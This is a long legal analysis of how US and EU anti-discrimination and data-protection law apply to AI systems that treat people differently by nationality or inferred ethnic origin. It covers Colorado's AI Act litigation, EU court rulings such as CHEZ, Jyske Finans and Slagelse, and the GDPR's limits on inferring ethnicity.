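Colorado's 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, would have required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination." The term covered both different treatment and unequal effects. The law made an exception for uses meant to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. It never took effect because the legislature postponed it to June 30, 2026, and then replaced it.

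On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the law, bringing six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. It argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities while exempting discrimination that advanced diversity. In its complaint, it predicted that companies would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared, and that "demographic calibration" would become the standard for compliance.

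This argument's objection to the exception for diversity is stronger than its prediction about calibration. The exception was easy to challenge because it treated discrimination differently depending on its purpose. The prediction depends on how companies would have responded, and they could have taken reasonable care by testing a tool on more accents and dialects, without adjusting anyone's result by group.

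No court has decided the question. On April 27, with Colorado's agreement, a magistrate judge paused the case and temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a statement by the privacy group EPIC, notes that the new law drops the duty of care and the required impact assessments, and that some or all of xAI's claims may therefore be moot.

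The new law mostly requires disclosure. A company that uses AI in an important decision must tell people so. If the result is bad for them, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what the decision was and what part the AI played. People can then ask what categories of personal data the system used, correct mistakes, and request a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The notices must be reasonably accessible to people with limited English.

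This could help the loan applicant with the problem of proof. If her rate is bad enough to count as an adverse outcome, she could learn what kinds of data went into it. The right to correct mistakes may help her less, because it doesn't cover "opinions, predictions, scores." If a lender's system wrongly classifies Ani Sarkissian as Iranian, the lender might call that a prediction, while she would call it a factual error.

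The law does not cover the salary question if the user asks a general chatbot. It exempts systems that answer questions, provided that no one markets or intends them for important decisions and their terms of use prohibit using them for such decisions.

Colorado's existing laws still govern discrimination itself. The replacement law confirms that both the vendor and the company using a system can be liable, each in proportion to its fault. It also voids contract terms that shift this liability from one to the other. A vendor is liable only if its customer used the product as intended.

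The lawsuit was still paused as of mid-November 2026. xAI has to file its request for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules, which are due before January 1. In late October, Crenshaw objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that companies would get the final rules only shortly before they had to follow them.

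The April order may give companies more time than the Chamber expects, because it also covers the replacement law and prevents punishment for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request. Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties, so they could be in effect for months before anyone can punish a violation.

### Are a chatbot's answers protected speech?

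xAI also argued that Colorado's first law violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. As quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), it said that the law made developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems." An AI company could raise a similar defense against any discrimination claim about a chatbot's answers.

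Courts haven't settled whether those answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, but she let the company raise its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

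xAI's other lawsuits haven't resolved it either. Its challenge to a California law on AI transparency is before the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight First Amendment Institute has argued for a relaxed standard of review for such laws. In Minnesota, it challenged a ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of people. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused an injunction in September mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue.

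Even if a chatbot's answers are speech, a company can't necessarily vary them by national origin. A company would naturally cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't force a web designer to make wedding websites for same-sex couples, because this would compel her to express a message she rejected. But both sides had agreed that she would serve gay customers and would refuse the same message whoever asked for it. A company is in her position if its chatbot won't explain pesticides to anyone, but not if the chatbot explains them to a user named Emily Clark and refuses a student who seems Iranian, because then the company is objecting to the customer rather than the message.

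The defense is also weak when the words are part of a transaction. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job ads into columns for men and women, because the ads proposed illegal discrimination in hiring. Interest rates and salary offers are also stated in words or numbers, but a lender can't avoid credit law by calling its rate an opinion.

A company has a better argument when the content itself is the product. In *Claybrooks v. ABC* (2012), two Black men sued under section 1981 because the TV show *The Bachelor* had never had a Black lead. A federal court in Tennessee dismissed the case, reasoning that casting decisions shape what a show expresses. In the history question, the chatbot's company could similarly argue that how it presents a territorial dispute to each audience is an editorial choice. The family question is close to this, since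 advice about leaving home expresses a view of what people owe their parents.

But a show broadcasts one program to everyone, while the chatbot gives each user a different answer based on a guess about that user. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that choosing and arranging posts by a platform's own standards is expressive. It expressly left open whether the same is true of algorithms that only give users what their online behavior suggests they want, and implicit personalization may belong in that category.

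The First Amendment defense can also weaken a company's position on intent. To claim an answer as its own expression, a company has to say that it chose to tell people of different origins different things. That would come close to admitting the intent that plaintiffs must prove under Section 1981 and California's Unruh Act. If the company says instead that the model learned the pattern without anyone's knowledge, it has a better answer on intent, but it is harder to say whose message the First Amendment would protect.

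## Nationality and ethnic origin in EU equality law

EU law has separate rules for nationality, meaning citizenship, and for ethnic origin, but no single equivalent of the US category of national origin. In the US, a worker can bring a national origin claim whether an employer rejected her for being born in Lagos, for having Nigerian parents or for her accent. The EU's nationality rules grew out of the single market and mainly protect citizens of EU countries. Its ban on ethnic discrimination protects everyone, but doesn't cover differences in treatment based on nationality. Neither set of rules expressly mentions country of birth.

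A company can therefore treat someone worse because of where they come from without clearly breaking either set of rules. How often that happens depends largely on what courts count as ethnic origin.

### Citizens of other EU countries

Article 18 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "any discrimination on grounds of nationality" in situations that EU law governs. A French citizen living in Berlin could rely on it if a German city charged her more than Germans to visit its museum. An Iranian citizen living there could not, because the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, said in *Vatsouras* (2009) that the article isn't meant to cover differences in treatment between EU citizens and citizens of other countries.

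It is also unclear how far Article 18 binds private companies. A German court asked the Court of Justice about this in *TÜV Rheinland LGA Products and Allianz IARD* (2020). A German woman had received breast implants that a French manufacturer had filled with industrial silicone. The manufacturer was insolvent, so she sued its insurer, whose policy covered only harm in France. The Court of Justice held that Article 18 didn't apply, because EU law didn't regulate this kind of insurance and the woman, who lived and had her operation in Germany, hadn't used her right to free movement. So it didn't decide whether one private party can rely on the article against another.

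The Court has applied the ban on nationality discrimination to some private bodies. In *Angonese* (2000), it held that private employers can't discriminate against workers from other EU countries. In *TopFit and Biffi* (2019), it applied the treaty to a German athletics association that had restricted an Italian amateur's participation in its championships. A court might treat a chatbot company differently, because the company has competitors, while an athletics association controls access to a whole sport.

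Two other laws deal with businesses more directly. Under the Services Directive of 2006, a business's general conditions for offering services to the public can't discriminate by nationality or place of residence unless objective criteria justify the difference. The Geo-blocking Regulation, which has applied since December 2018, also protects citizens of non-EU countries who live in the EU. It stops online traders from blocking customers because of their nationality or residence, or redirecting them to another country's site without their consent. Under the regulation, a cloud-storage company can charge different prices on its German and Polish sites, but it generally has to let a customer in Germany buy from the Polish site on the terms it offers Polish customers. This rule probably applies to chatbot subscriptions too, although it has an exception for services that mainly provide access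 to copyrighted works.

These laws would do little to limit a chatbot's answers, because they govern the terms a company offers to the public, and a salary figure calculated for one user isn't one of those terms. Both laws also exclude financial services, including credit and insurance.

The EU has partly closed that gap for borrowers with the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from November 20, 2026. Under the directive, credit conditions can't discriminate against legal residents of the EU because of their nationality or place of residence, or on other grounds such as ethnic origin. Lenders can still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them.

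### What counts as ethnic origin

The Race Equality Directive of 2000 bans discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in employment, education, social protection, and the supply of goods and services to the public. Governments must turn a directive into national law, so a victim in Bulgaria sues under a Bulgarian statute, which courts interpret in light of the directive.

Birkelund explains in a set of training slides that the directive excludes nationality so that member states keep control of their immigration policies. Birkelund's example is Kamberaj, an Albanian long-term resident of Italy who was refused a housing benefit because he was a non-EU citizen, not because of his ethnic origin. The directive therefore couldn't help him, although separate EU rules for long-term residents could.

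In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that normally put its meters less than two meters above the ground. In mostly Roma districts, it put them on pylons at a height of six to seven meters, to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova ran a shop in one of these districts and couldn't read her meter. She wasn't Roma, but the Court held that the directive protected her because it covers anyone disadvantaged on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, not only members of the group concerned.

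The company had said in other proceedings that mainly Roma people tampered with meters. When a court asked for evidence, the company replied that this was common knowledge. For almost 25 years, it had also placed every household's meter high up, whether or not anyone there had ever tampered with one. The Court of Justice said that all this could suggest ethnic stereotyping. The practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. The Bulgarian court had to make the final decision, but according to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, the company agreed to move the meters to an acceptable height before that court ruled.

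*CHEZ* matters for AI systems that guess a user's background. A Dane whom a system mistakes for a Nigerian because of his VPN has a fairly weak case in the US, but in the EU he could argue that his supposed Nigerian background was the ground for the treatment, just as her neighbors' Roma background was for Nikolova. Her situation differed in that she suffered alongside real members of the group, but the Court's reasoning seems broad enough to cover both.

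Two years later, in *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court took a much narrower view. Ismar Huskic and his partner had applied for a loan to buy a used car in Denmark. Huskic was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, had lived in Denmark since 1993 and had been a Danish citizen since 2000. The lender saw his birthplace on his driving license and asked for a copy of his passport or residence permit. It asked nothing more of his partner, who was born in Denmark. The lender applied this rule to everyone born outside the EU and a few associated countries, and said it was following money-laundering law.

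The Court found neither direct nor indirect ethnic discrimination. It reasoned that country of birth is only one of many factors in ethnic origin, and that one can't presume that each state has a single ethnic group. This is true, but the Court also used it to reject the claim of indirect discrimination. Huskic's side argued that the rule favored ethnic Danes. The Court answered that indirect discrimination requires a disadvantage to a particular ethnic group, and that this rule applied equally to everyone born outside the listed countries. On that reasoning, a lender faces less legal risk if it burdens foreigners from a hundred countries than if it burdens only Bosnians.

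The Court repeated this approach in later cases. In *Maniero*, according to Math's *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin* (2026), it saw no evidence that requiring a particular degree for a scholarship affected one ethnic group more than others. In a case from Upper Austria, it held that requiring all non-EU citizens to know the language before getting housing assistance fell outside the directive.

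### The Danish housing case

Denmark requires some neighborhoods to cut their share of public family housing to 40% by 2030, through sales, demolition or conversion. The requirement applies to areas that have certain social problems, such as high unemployment or crime, and where "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half the residents for five years. Tenants can lose their homes as a result. Areas with similar problems but fewer such residents don't have to make these cuts. According to *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing*, most of the people affected in the cases before the Court were Danish citizens.

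Denmark defended the law with arguments from *Jyske Finans*. In Math's summary, it argued that the law's category rested only on birthplace and citizenship and covered 88% of the world's population, who have no ethnicity in common. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta replied that the group's members needed nothing in common except that Danish legislators saw them as not belonging to "us." She classified the law as direct discrimination on this basis, as Greco describes in *Access to Public Housing in Denmark Before the CJEU*.

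The Court of Justice was more cautious in *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025), known as *Slagelse*. It kept the rule that a single factor, such as nationality or birthplace, isn't enough to establish ethnic origin. But it held that a criterion can be based on ethnic origin even if it covers several ethnic origins. The Danish criterion combined a person's birthplace, their parents' birthplaces and nationality, and a list of Western countries. The Court left the Danish court to decide whether the law was based on the residents' ethnic origin. If so, it is direct discrimination, because residents face a higher risk of losing their homes than people in comparable areas. This holds even though some of the residents are ethnically Danish.

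If the Danish court found no direct discrimination, it would have to consider indirect discrimination. The Court of Justice said that indirect discrimination can exist even when the disadvantage affects more than one ethnic origin, which removes the strangest requirement of *Jyske Finans*.

It also said that the documents behind a law can help show what the law is based on. Sarah Ganty, a legal scholar, told Courthouse News that loaded words such as "ghetto" can help prove discrimination. For an AI system, the comparable documents would be its system prompt, training guidelines and the emails about both.

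*Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing* praises the judgment as a departure from *Jyske Finans*. De Vries and Ganty (2026), in *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, welcome the ruling on broad categories but object that the Court still insists on several factors. They argue that a single feature, such as a surname, a nationality or a skin color, can be the whole reason for treating someone as an outsider, and that insisting on several lets governments discriminate through criteria that the directive doesn't protect. Atalay (2026), in *When Context Disappears*, criticizes the Court for dealing with stigma and eviction separately although the law used one to justify the other.

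De Vries and Ganty wrote in March 2026 that the EU ruling left very little room to deny direct discrimination. On November 23, Denmark's Supreme Court nevertheless found no direct discrimination in seven cases about a neighborhood in Helsingør where a housing association had ended 91 leases. The court held that the "non-Western" criterion is neutral and doesn't measure ethnic origin, and it found no evidence that particular ethnic groups were at a disadvantage, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*. Frederik Waage, a Danish law professor, said the EU ruling gave the courts some leeway, which was "being fully taken advantage of."

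The Supreme Court's reading is hard to reconcile with *Slagelse*, especially on disadvantage, because the EU court had said that a law can disadvantage several ethnic groups at once. But the reading shows that national courts applying the EU judgment may still reach results that both the judgment's critics and its supporters thought unlikely.

### A citizenship form and a guess from several cues

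If ethnic origin depends on a combination of factors, a language model may come closer to ethnic discrimination than a paper form that records only citizenship, which the directive excludes from its scope. Ani's surname, Sarkissian, her sentence in Armenian and her question about Armenian Christmas are signs of ancestry, language and religion. If a model gives her a worse answer because of them, it is reacting to something very like ethnic origin as the Court defines it.

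A name and a religion are weak evidence of citizenship. Ani is French even though these cues point to Armenia. This weakens the objection a company could make that the model used the cues only to estimate her citizenship, which a form could have asked for. The objection would be stronger if the system had stored "probably an Armenian citizen" and used nothing else, although a court could still ask, as in *CHEZ*, whether ethnic origin was the real reason.

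The number of cues isn't decisive. A single surname may lead a model to treat someone as Armenian, the situation that worries de Vries and Ganty. Three cues could also have unrelated effects, for example if a model gives shorter answers to people who write in Armenian and handles unusual surnames badly.

A tester could separate these possibilities by changing the cues one at a time and then together. Suppose a surname, a language and a religious holiday each raise a quoted interest rate by 0.1 percentage points. If all three together raise it by 0.3 points, the model may be reacting to each separately. If they raise it by 1.5 points, the combination matters, most likely because the model has recognized a group.

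The argument seems right, but no court appears to have ruled on it. The Danish Supreme Court has now called a combination of birthplace, parentage and citizenship neutral. That criterion used neither language nor religion, so a model's combination would look more ethnic.

### Intent, accuracy and justification

Under the directive, direct discrimination means treating someone worse than others in a comparable situation because of their racial or ethnic origin. It doesn't require hostility or even fault. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training center refused to hire Elisabeth Dekker, its best candidate, because she was pregnant and its insurer wouldn't reimburse her sick pay. The Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination even though the financial problem was real, and that she didn't have to prove the employer was at fault.

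The ban on direct discrimination also has few exceptions. The Race Equality Directive allows some ethnic requirements for jobs that genuinely need them, and measures to compensate for disadvantages. A company that sells a service can't justify direct discrimination by showing that it saves money or prevents fraud.

Statistical accuracy isn't a defense either, although the leading case is about sex. A 2004 EU directive let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged this exception, and the Court of Justice struck it down in *Test-Achats* (2011), with effect from December 21, 2012.

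The Court's reasoning was narrower than the US Supreme Court's in *Manhart*. It said that the directive's purpose was equal treatment of men and women, and that an exception with no time limit worked against that purpose. It didn't rule out all use of accurate group statistics, and insurers still use age. Advocate General Juliane Kokott went further, arguing that sex was only a convenient stand-in for habits and circumstances that are harder to measure, and that nobody would accept health premiums based on skin color even if skin cancer rates differed. The Race Equality Directive has never had an exception for insurance, so a lender or insurer has even less legal basis for using accurate figures about an ethnic group.

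Indirect discrimination is easier to justify than direct discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of some ethnic origins at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. This test can still be demanding, as *CHEZ* shows. The Court accepted that preventing fraud and accidents was a legitimate aim and that placing meters high up probably helped. But the company had to prove that tampering was still a serious risk in the district and that no less restrictive method would work. Other Bulgarian electricity companies had reportedly lowered their meters and used other techniques to prevent tampering. Even if there was no alternative, the Court thought the harm was probably disproportionate, because honest customers couldn't check their consumption and the practice branded them all as suspects.

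A claimant first has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and then the company has to prove that there was none. This rule can help people who face an opaque system. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid men 6.85% more than women on average, and employees couldn't see how their pay was set. The Court of Justice held that under such a system, a gap in averages across a fairly large number of employees is enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice rejected a Russian-born engineer. The Court held that the engineer had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence of discrimination.

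*Danfoss* concerned sex discrimination and *Meister* mainly concerned the right to information, but courts could apply both to a language model. If paired prompts show that a model treats users with Persian names differently from users with German names, a company that can't explain its model will struggle to prove that ethnic origin played no part.

### Discrimination that an algorithm has learned

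Only indirect discrimination has a general defense, so it matters how courts classify a pattern that a model learned from data. In *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Philipp Hacker expected most such cases to be indirect, because a system usually relies on apparently neutral inputs such as a postcode or browsing history and is not programmed to use ethnic origin. The company can then try to justify the result by showing that its predictions are accurate.

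In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that direct discrimination covers more algorithmic systems than lawyers assume, and that calling everything indirect gives companies a defense they shouldn't have. A system can discriminate directly by using a criterion that can't be separated from a protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a British council let pensioners swim for free when women reached pension age at 60 and men at 65. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination against a 61-year-old man, despite the council's benign motive. An algorithm can learn such a criterion without anyone choosing it. For example, an experimental hiring tool at Amazon marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

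A court can also find direct discrimination by examining how a decision was made. If a manager's prejudice influences a choice, the discrimination is direct even if the manager is unaware of that prejudice. Adams-Prassl and colleagues argue that an algorithm can acquire such prejudice from the human decisions it learned from.

Their argument about inseparable criteria works better for sex than for ethnic origin. Only women attend a women's college, but hardly any single input matches an ethnic group exactly, and in *Jyske Finans* the Court rejected even country of birth. The test in *CHEZ* works better because it depends on the reason for the treatment, not on whether the criterion matches the group perfectly. It also covers practices that a company keeps for ethnic reasons. If nobody knew about the pattern, however, a court would have to decide whether a model's learned association counts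 as a reason. Treating it as one seems more sensible than calling the practice neutral, at least where the model changes its answer when only the signs of ethnic origin change.

Generative AI raises a further problem because it produces text and images, not only decisions or scores. Hacker, Brent Mittelstadt, Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius and Sandra Wachter discuss this in *Generative Discrimination* (2024). Abusive output about a group can amount to harassment, which the directive also bans. Harder cases include an image generator that mostly draws white men when users ask for people in important jobs. Each picture may be lawful, but together they make everyone else less visible. *Generative Discrimination* argues that developers and the companies that deploy these systems should both be liable for discriminatory output, and that EU law should require more testing, because current law wasn't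 written to address such cumulative harm.

A chatbot that refuses one user and helps another is an easier case than the image generator, because a court can compare two people who made the same request, only one of whom got help.

### Car insurance in Italy and credit in Finland

*Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (Fabris et al., 2021) tested whether Italian insurers price by origin. The researchers requested quotes through a popular comparison website, changing one detail of the driver at a time. Birthplace had a direct and sizeable effect on the price, mostly to the disadvantage of drivers born abroad or in certain Italian cities. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos was quoted €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. Sex also affected prices, almost a decade after *Test-Achats* took effect.

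Under *Jyske Finans*, an insurance surcharge based on a driver's birthplace isn't direct ethnic discrimination, because birthplace alone doesn't establish ethnic origin. Drivers would have a stronger claim of indirect discrimination, now that the Court of Justice has accepted in *Slagelse* that a rule can disadvantage several ethnic groups together. The insurer would then have to show why it needs birthplace when it knows the driver's age, address and accident record. Cox (2015) expected *CHEZ* to cause similar trouble for companies that charge extortionate insurance premiums in Roma districts.

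A Romanian-born driver might also argue that birthplace is a proxy for nationality, but this would raise the question that *TÜV Rheinland* left open. Italian law is simpler here because it bans discrimination based on "national or ethnic origin." The directive allows member states to protect more people than it requires.

In 2015, a man in rural Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender's scoring system turned him down based on how often people of his sex, age, mother tongue and area of residence failed to pay, not on his own income or payment history. Men scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers scored lower than the country's Swedish-speaking minority. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

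The National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the lender's method was direct discrimination on several grounds. The lender's statistics may well have been accurate, but they were about people other than the applicant. The tribunal prohibited the lender from using the method and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

The tribunal could rely on Finnish law, which lists language as a separate ground. The Race Equality Directive doesn't, so a claimant in a country with narrower rules would have to show that mother tongue was a proxy for ethnic origin, and mother tongue alone might not be enough to show this.

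### The loan offer

The legal result depends on which attribute the AI agent uses when a lender in the EU has it quote different rates based on an applicant's origin.

| The rate depends on | Main EU rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded citizenship | Consumer Credit Directive | Unlawful unless objective criteria justify it |
| Country of birth alone | Race Equality Directive, indirect discrimination | Uncertain, but the lender may have to justify it |
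| Origin guessed from name, language and religion | Race Equality Directive, direct discrimination | Probably unlawful, even if the prediction is accurate |
| Short credit history | Race Equality Directive, indirect discrimination | Lawful if the lender can justify it |

Our lender is probably in the worst position of the four because it uses inferred origin. Suppose its records show that 6% of borrowers from one ethnic group default, compared with 4% of everyone else. If it charged the group a higher interest rate, that rate would also apply to the 94% who repay, and the lender couldn't defend it by proving that the figures are right. EU data-protection law also restricts inferring someone's ethnic origin.

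The lender would avoid the Race Equality Directive by switching to recorded citizenship, but it would then need a good reason under the credit rules. The risk that a borrower will have to leave the country might be one, though it would hardly apply to an Iranian with permanent residence, as it would to someone whose residence permit expires next year. It is also debatable whether an interest rate is one of the credit directive's "conditions to be fulfilled for being granted a credit" or only a term of the loan.

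A lender that charges more for a short credit history has a better case, but would still have to meet the test in *CHEZ*. Its own records should show that a short history predicts default. It should also check whether rent payments, bank statements or a credit report from abroad would predict default equally well, and keep the extra charge in proportion to the extra risk.

The applicant still sees only one number. But if a consumer group submitted matched applications and found a consistent gap, the lender would probably have to explain it. That is an advantage over US law, where the burden of proving intentional discrimination normally stays with the plaintiff throughout the case.

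### The chemistry question

Suppose a student in Berlin asks a chatbot how a class of pesticides acts on the nervous system, and it refuses because she seems Iranian. The Race Equality Directive covers education, so it applies if her university provides the chatbot. It probably also applies if she uses a personal account, since the company offers a service to the public. A free chatbot may count as a service too. In *Papasavvas* (2014), the Court of Justice held, under a different directive, that an online newspaper can be a paid service when advertisers rather than readers pay for it.

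"Iranian" is a nationality shared by Persians, Azeris, Kurds and Armenians, among others. If the chatbot refuses only people whose account lists Iranian citizenship, the company can argue that the directive excludes such cases. Article 18 wouldn't help the student either, because she isn't an EU citizen.

A chatbot usually has no such record, however. If it refused because of a Persian name, a few words of Persian and a mention of Ramadan, that would look like direct ethnic discrimination, even though the model doesn't distinguish Persians from Kurds, because *Slagelse* allows for a criterion that spans several groups. The company couldn't rely on the danger of chemical weapons, because security is no defense to direct discrimination here. If a court considered the refusal indirect discrimination instead, security would be a legitimate aim, but refusing people who seem Iranian would be a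 poor way to pursue it, because anyone else could still get the answer.

The student wouldn't have to show that the company intended any of this. She would need evidence of the pattern, such as the answers to the same question asked repeatedly under different names, and the company would then have to prove that ethnic origin played no part.

The directive would not cover a public university's screening of students by citizenship, but human rights law would. The Netherlands barred Iranian citizens from some nuclear facilities and related master's courses to carry out United Nations sanctions. In 2012, the Dutch Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination because the government hadn't adequately justified singling out everyone with Iranian nationality.

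## EU rules on inferring where a person comes from

EU equality law applies when a company treats someone worse because of their ethnic origin. Data protection law can apply earlier, when the company's system guesses that origin. Suppose a lender's AI agent infers from an applicant's messages that she is probably Armenian, but quotes her the same rate as everyone else. The lender hasn't discriminated against her, but it may have broken data protection law by inferring her origin.

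The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person, and companies need a legal basis for whatever they do with that information.

### Ethnic origin and nationality

Unless an exception applies, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", religious beliefs, political opinions, health and a few other things. Nationality isn't on the list. A bank can therefore record that Ani Sarkissian is a French citizen under the GDPR's ordinary rules, which require it to have a reason, such as carrying out a contract with her, and to collect no more data than it needs.

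In equality law, a single factor such as birthplace isn't enough to establish ethnic origin. Article 9 has a looser test, because the data only have to reveal ethnic origin. Ani's surname might therefore be sensitive data even if it wouldn't be enough for a discrimination claim.

### Names, language and chat history

The leading case on inferred data is *OT* (2022). The head of a Lithuanian organization that received public money had failed to file a declaration of interests, parts of which the country's ethics commission would have published online. One question for the Court of Justice was whether the name of a person's partner is sensitive data, since readers can usually infer sexual orientation from the names of both partners. The Court held that Article 9 of the GDPR covers data that reveal sensitive information indirectly. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* called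 this a very broad reading.

The reasoning should extend to ethnic origin, which is on the same list. It would probably cover Ani's chat history if she writes in Armenian or asks about Armenian Christmas, and perhaps her surname alone.

Read literally, the ruling could make almost any customer list sensitive data. The Court indicated some limits in *Case C-474/24* (2026), in which four athletes objected to Austrian anti-doping bodies publishing their names and bans. It held that a doping ban doesn't in principle reveal anything about an athlete's health. Naming the banned substance generally doesn't either, though it can when combined with other information.

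By analogy, a time zone or a British spelling does not reveal ethnic origin on its own, but a surname, a language and a religious holiday together probably do. A distinctive surname alone is harder to classify. The UK's data protection authority, which applies a law derived from the GDPR, treats names as sensitive when an organization uses them specifically because they indicate ethnic origin. This rule is workable but hard to reconcile with the Court's view that a company's purpose doesn't matter.

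### Wrong guesses and guesses that nobody stores

The Court took that view in *Meta Platforms* (2023), which concerned Facebook's collection of data on its users' visits to other websites. It said that Article 9 applies even if the company doesn't want the sensitive information, and even if the information is wrong. If a chatbot guesses from Ani's surname that she is Persian, the company can't use the fact that she is Armenian as a defense.

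An inference about a person can fall under EU data protection law even if it is uncertain. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court of Justice held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even though customers may be buying the medicines for someone else.

Deleting a guess about a user's origin after each answer wouldn't avoid Article 9, because the GDPR's definition of processing includes using data as well as storing it. How the law applies is less clear when a language model never writes its guess down, or reacts to a word without guessing anything about the user.

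A court might not need to determine what happened inside the model, because the test is what the data can reveal, and the chat already contains the surname and the language. But this reading would make most long chat histories sensitive. In *Meta Platforms*, the Court similarly said that if a company collects sensitive and other data together without separating them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. No court seems to have applied these rulings to a language model's guesses about origin.

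### Consent and public information

A company can process data covered by Article 9 only under one of the article's own exceptions, which the Court interprets strictly. Having a legitimate business interest or needing the data for a contract is not enough.

The most useful exception is the user's explicit consent to using the data for specified purposes. Accepting general terms of service isn't enough. A chatbot could ask users whether it may use what their messages reveal about their ethnic background to adapt its advice, and work normally for those who decline. A switch labeled "personalize my experience" is probably too vague, because few people would understand that it covers guesses about their ancestry.

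If Ani asks for an Armenian Christmas menu, a court might treat the request as consent to use what it suggests about her origin for the menu. The court would be much less likely to treat it as consent to store "Armenian" in her profile and use it later for career advice.

Consent also has to be freely given, so a lender would have trouble relying on it if applicants had to agree to get a loan. Consent only lifts the ban on processing. An applicant who lets the lender infer her ethnic origin hasn't agreed to pay a higher interest rate because of it, and the Race Equality Directive would still apply.

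The other exception is for data that a person has "manifestly made public". A private chat doesn't qualify, and even a public statement has limited effect. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court held that this didn't allow Meta to personalize ads using other data about his orientation from outside its platform. Similarly, an Armenian novelist who discusses her ancestry in interviews hasn't given a chatbot company permission to look for signs of it in her messages.

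### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Nationality has some protection even without Article 9, as a Dutch scandal shows. For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters when they claimed childcare benefits. It often responded to small mistakes by demanding full repayment, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

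Foreign citizens can get the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, so the authority had a reason to check some applicants' status. But it also used Dutch citizenship as an indicator in the self-learning model that scored applications for risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how officials then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why the model had picked them.

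Staff also used nationality to look for organized fraud. After a report about 120 to 150 Ghanaian citizens, they searched for all applicants with Ghanaian nationality, about 6,000 people. The authority should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in January 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for about 1.4 million people.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that all of this was unlawful, because the tax authority didn't need the data for these purposes. It also found that using nationality in the risk model and the fraud searches was discriminatory and therefore breached the GDPR's requirement to process data fairly. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that contained more than 270,000 people.

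Citizenship was a poor way to find ineligible applicants, because most foreign citizens in the Netherlands live there lawfully. The tax authority could have checked their residence status directly. A lender that switched to recorded citizenship would avoid Article 9 but face the same objection, because it could check when a residence permit expires instead.

### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company can make them if they are necessary for a contract, a law allows them or the person explicitly consents. The person can demand that a human review the decision unless it rests on a law with its own safeguards. If the decision uses Article 9 data, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

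In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it argued, as other companies had, that only the bank had made a decision.

Under the ruling, the vendor of an AI hiring tool may be making automated decisions about applicants if recruiters nearly always follow the tool's scores. This resembles the theory in *Mobley v. Workday*, but an applicant in the EU wouldn't have to show that the vendor was the employer's agent.

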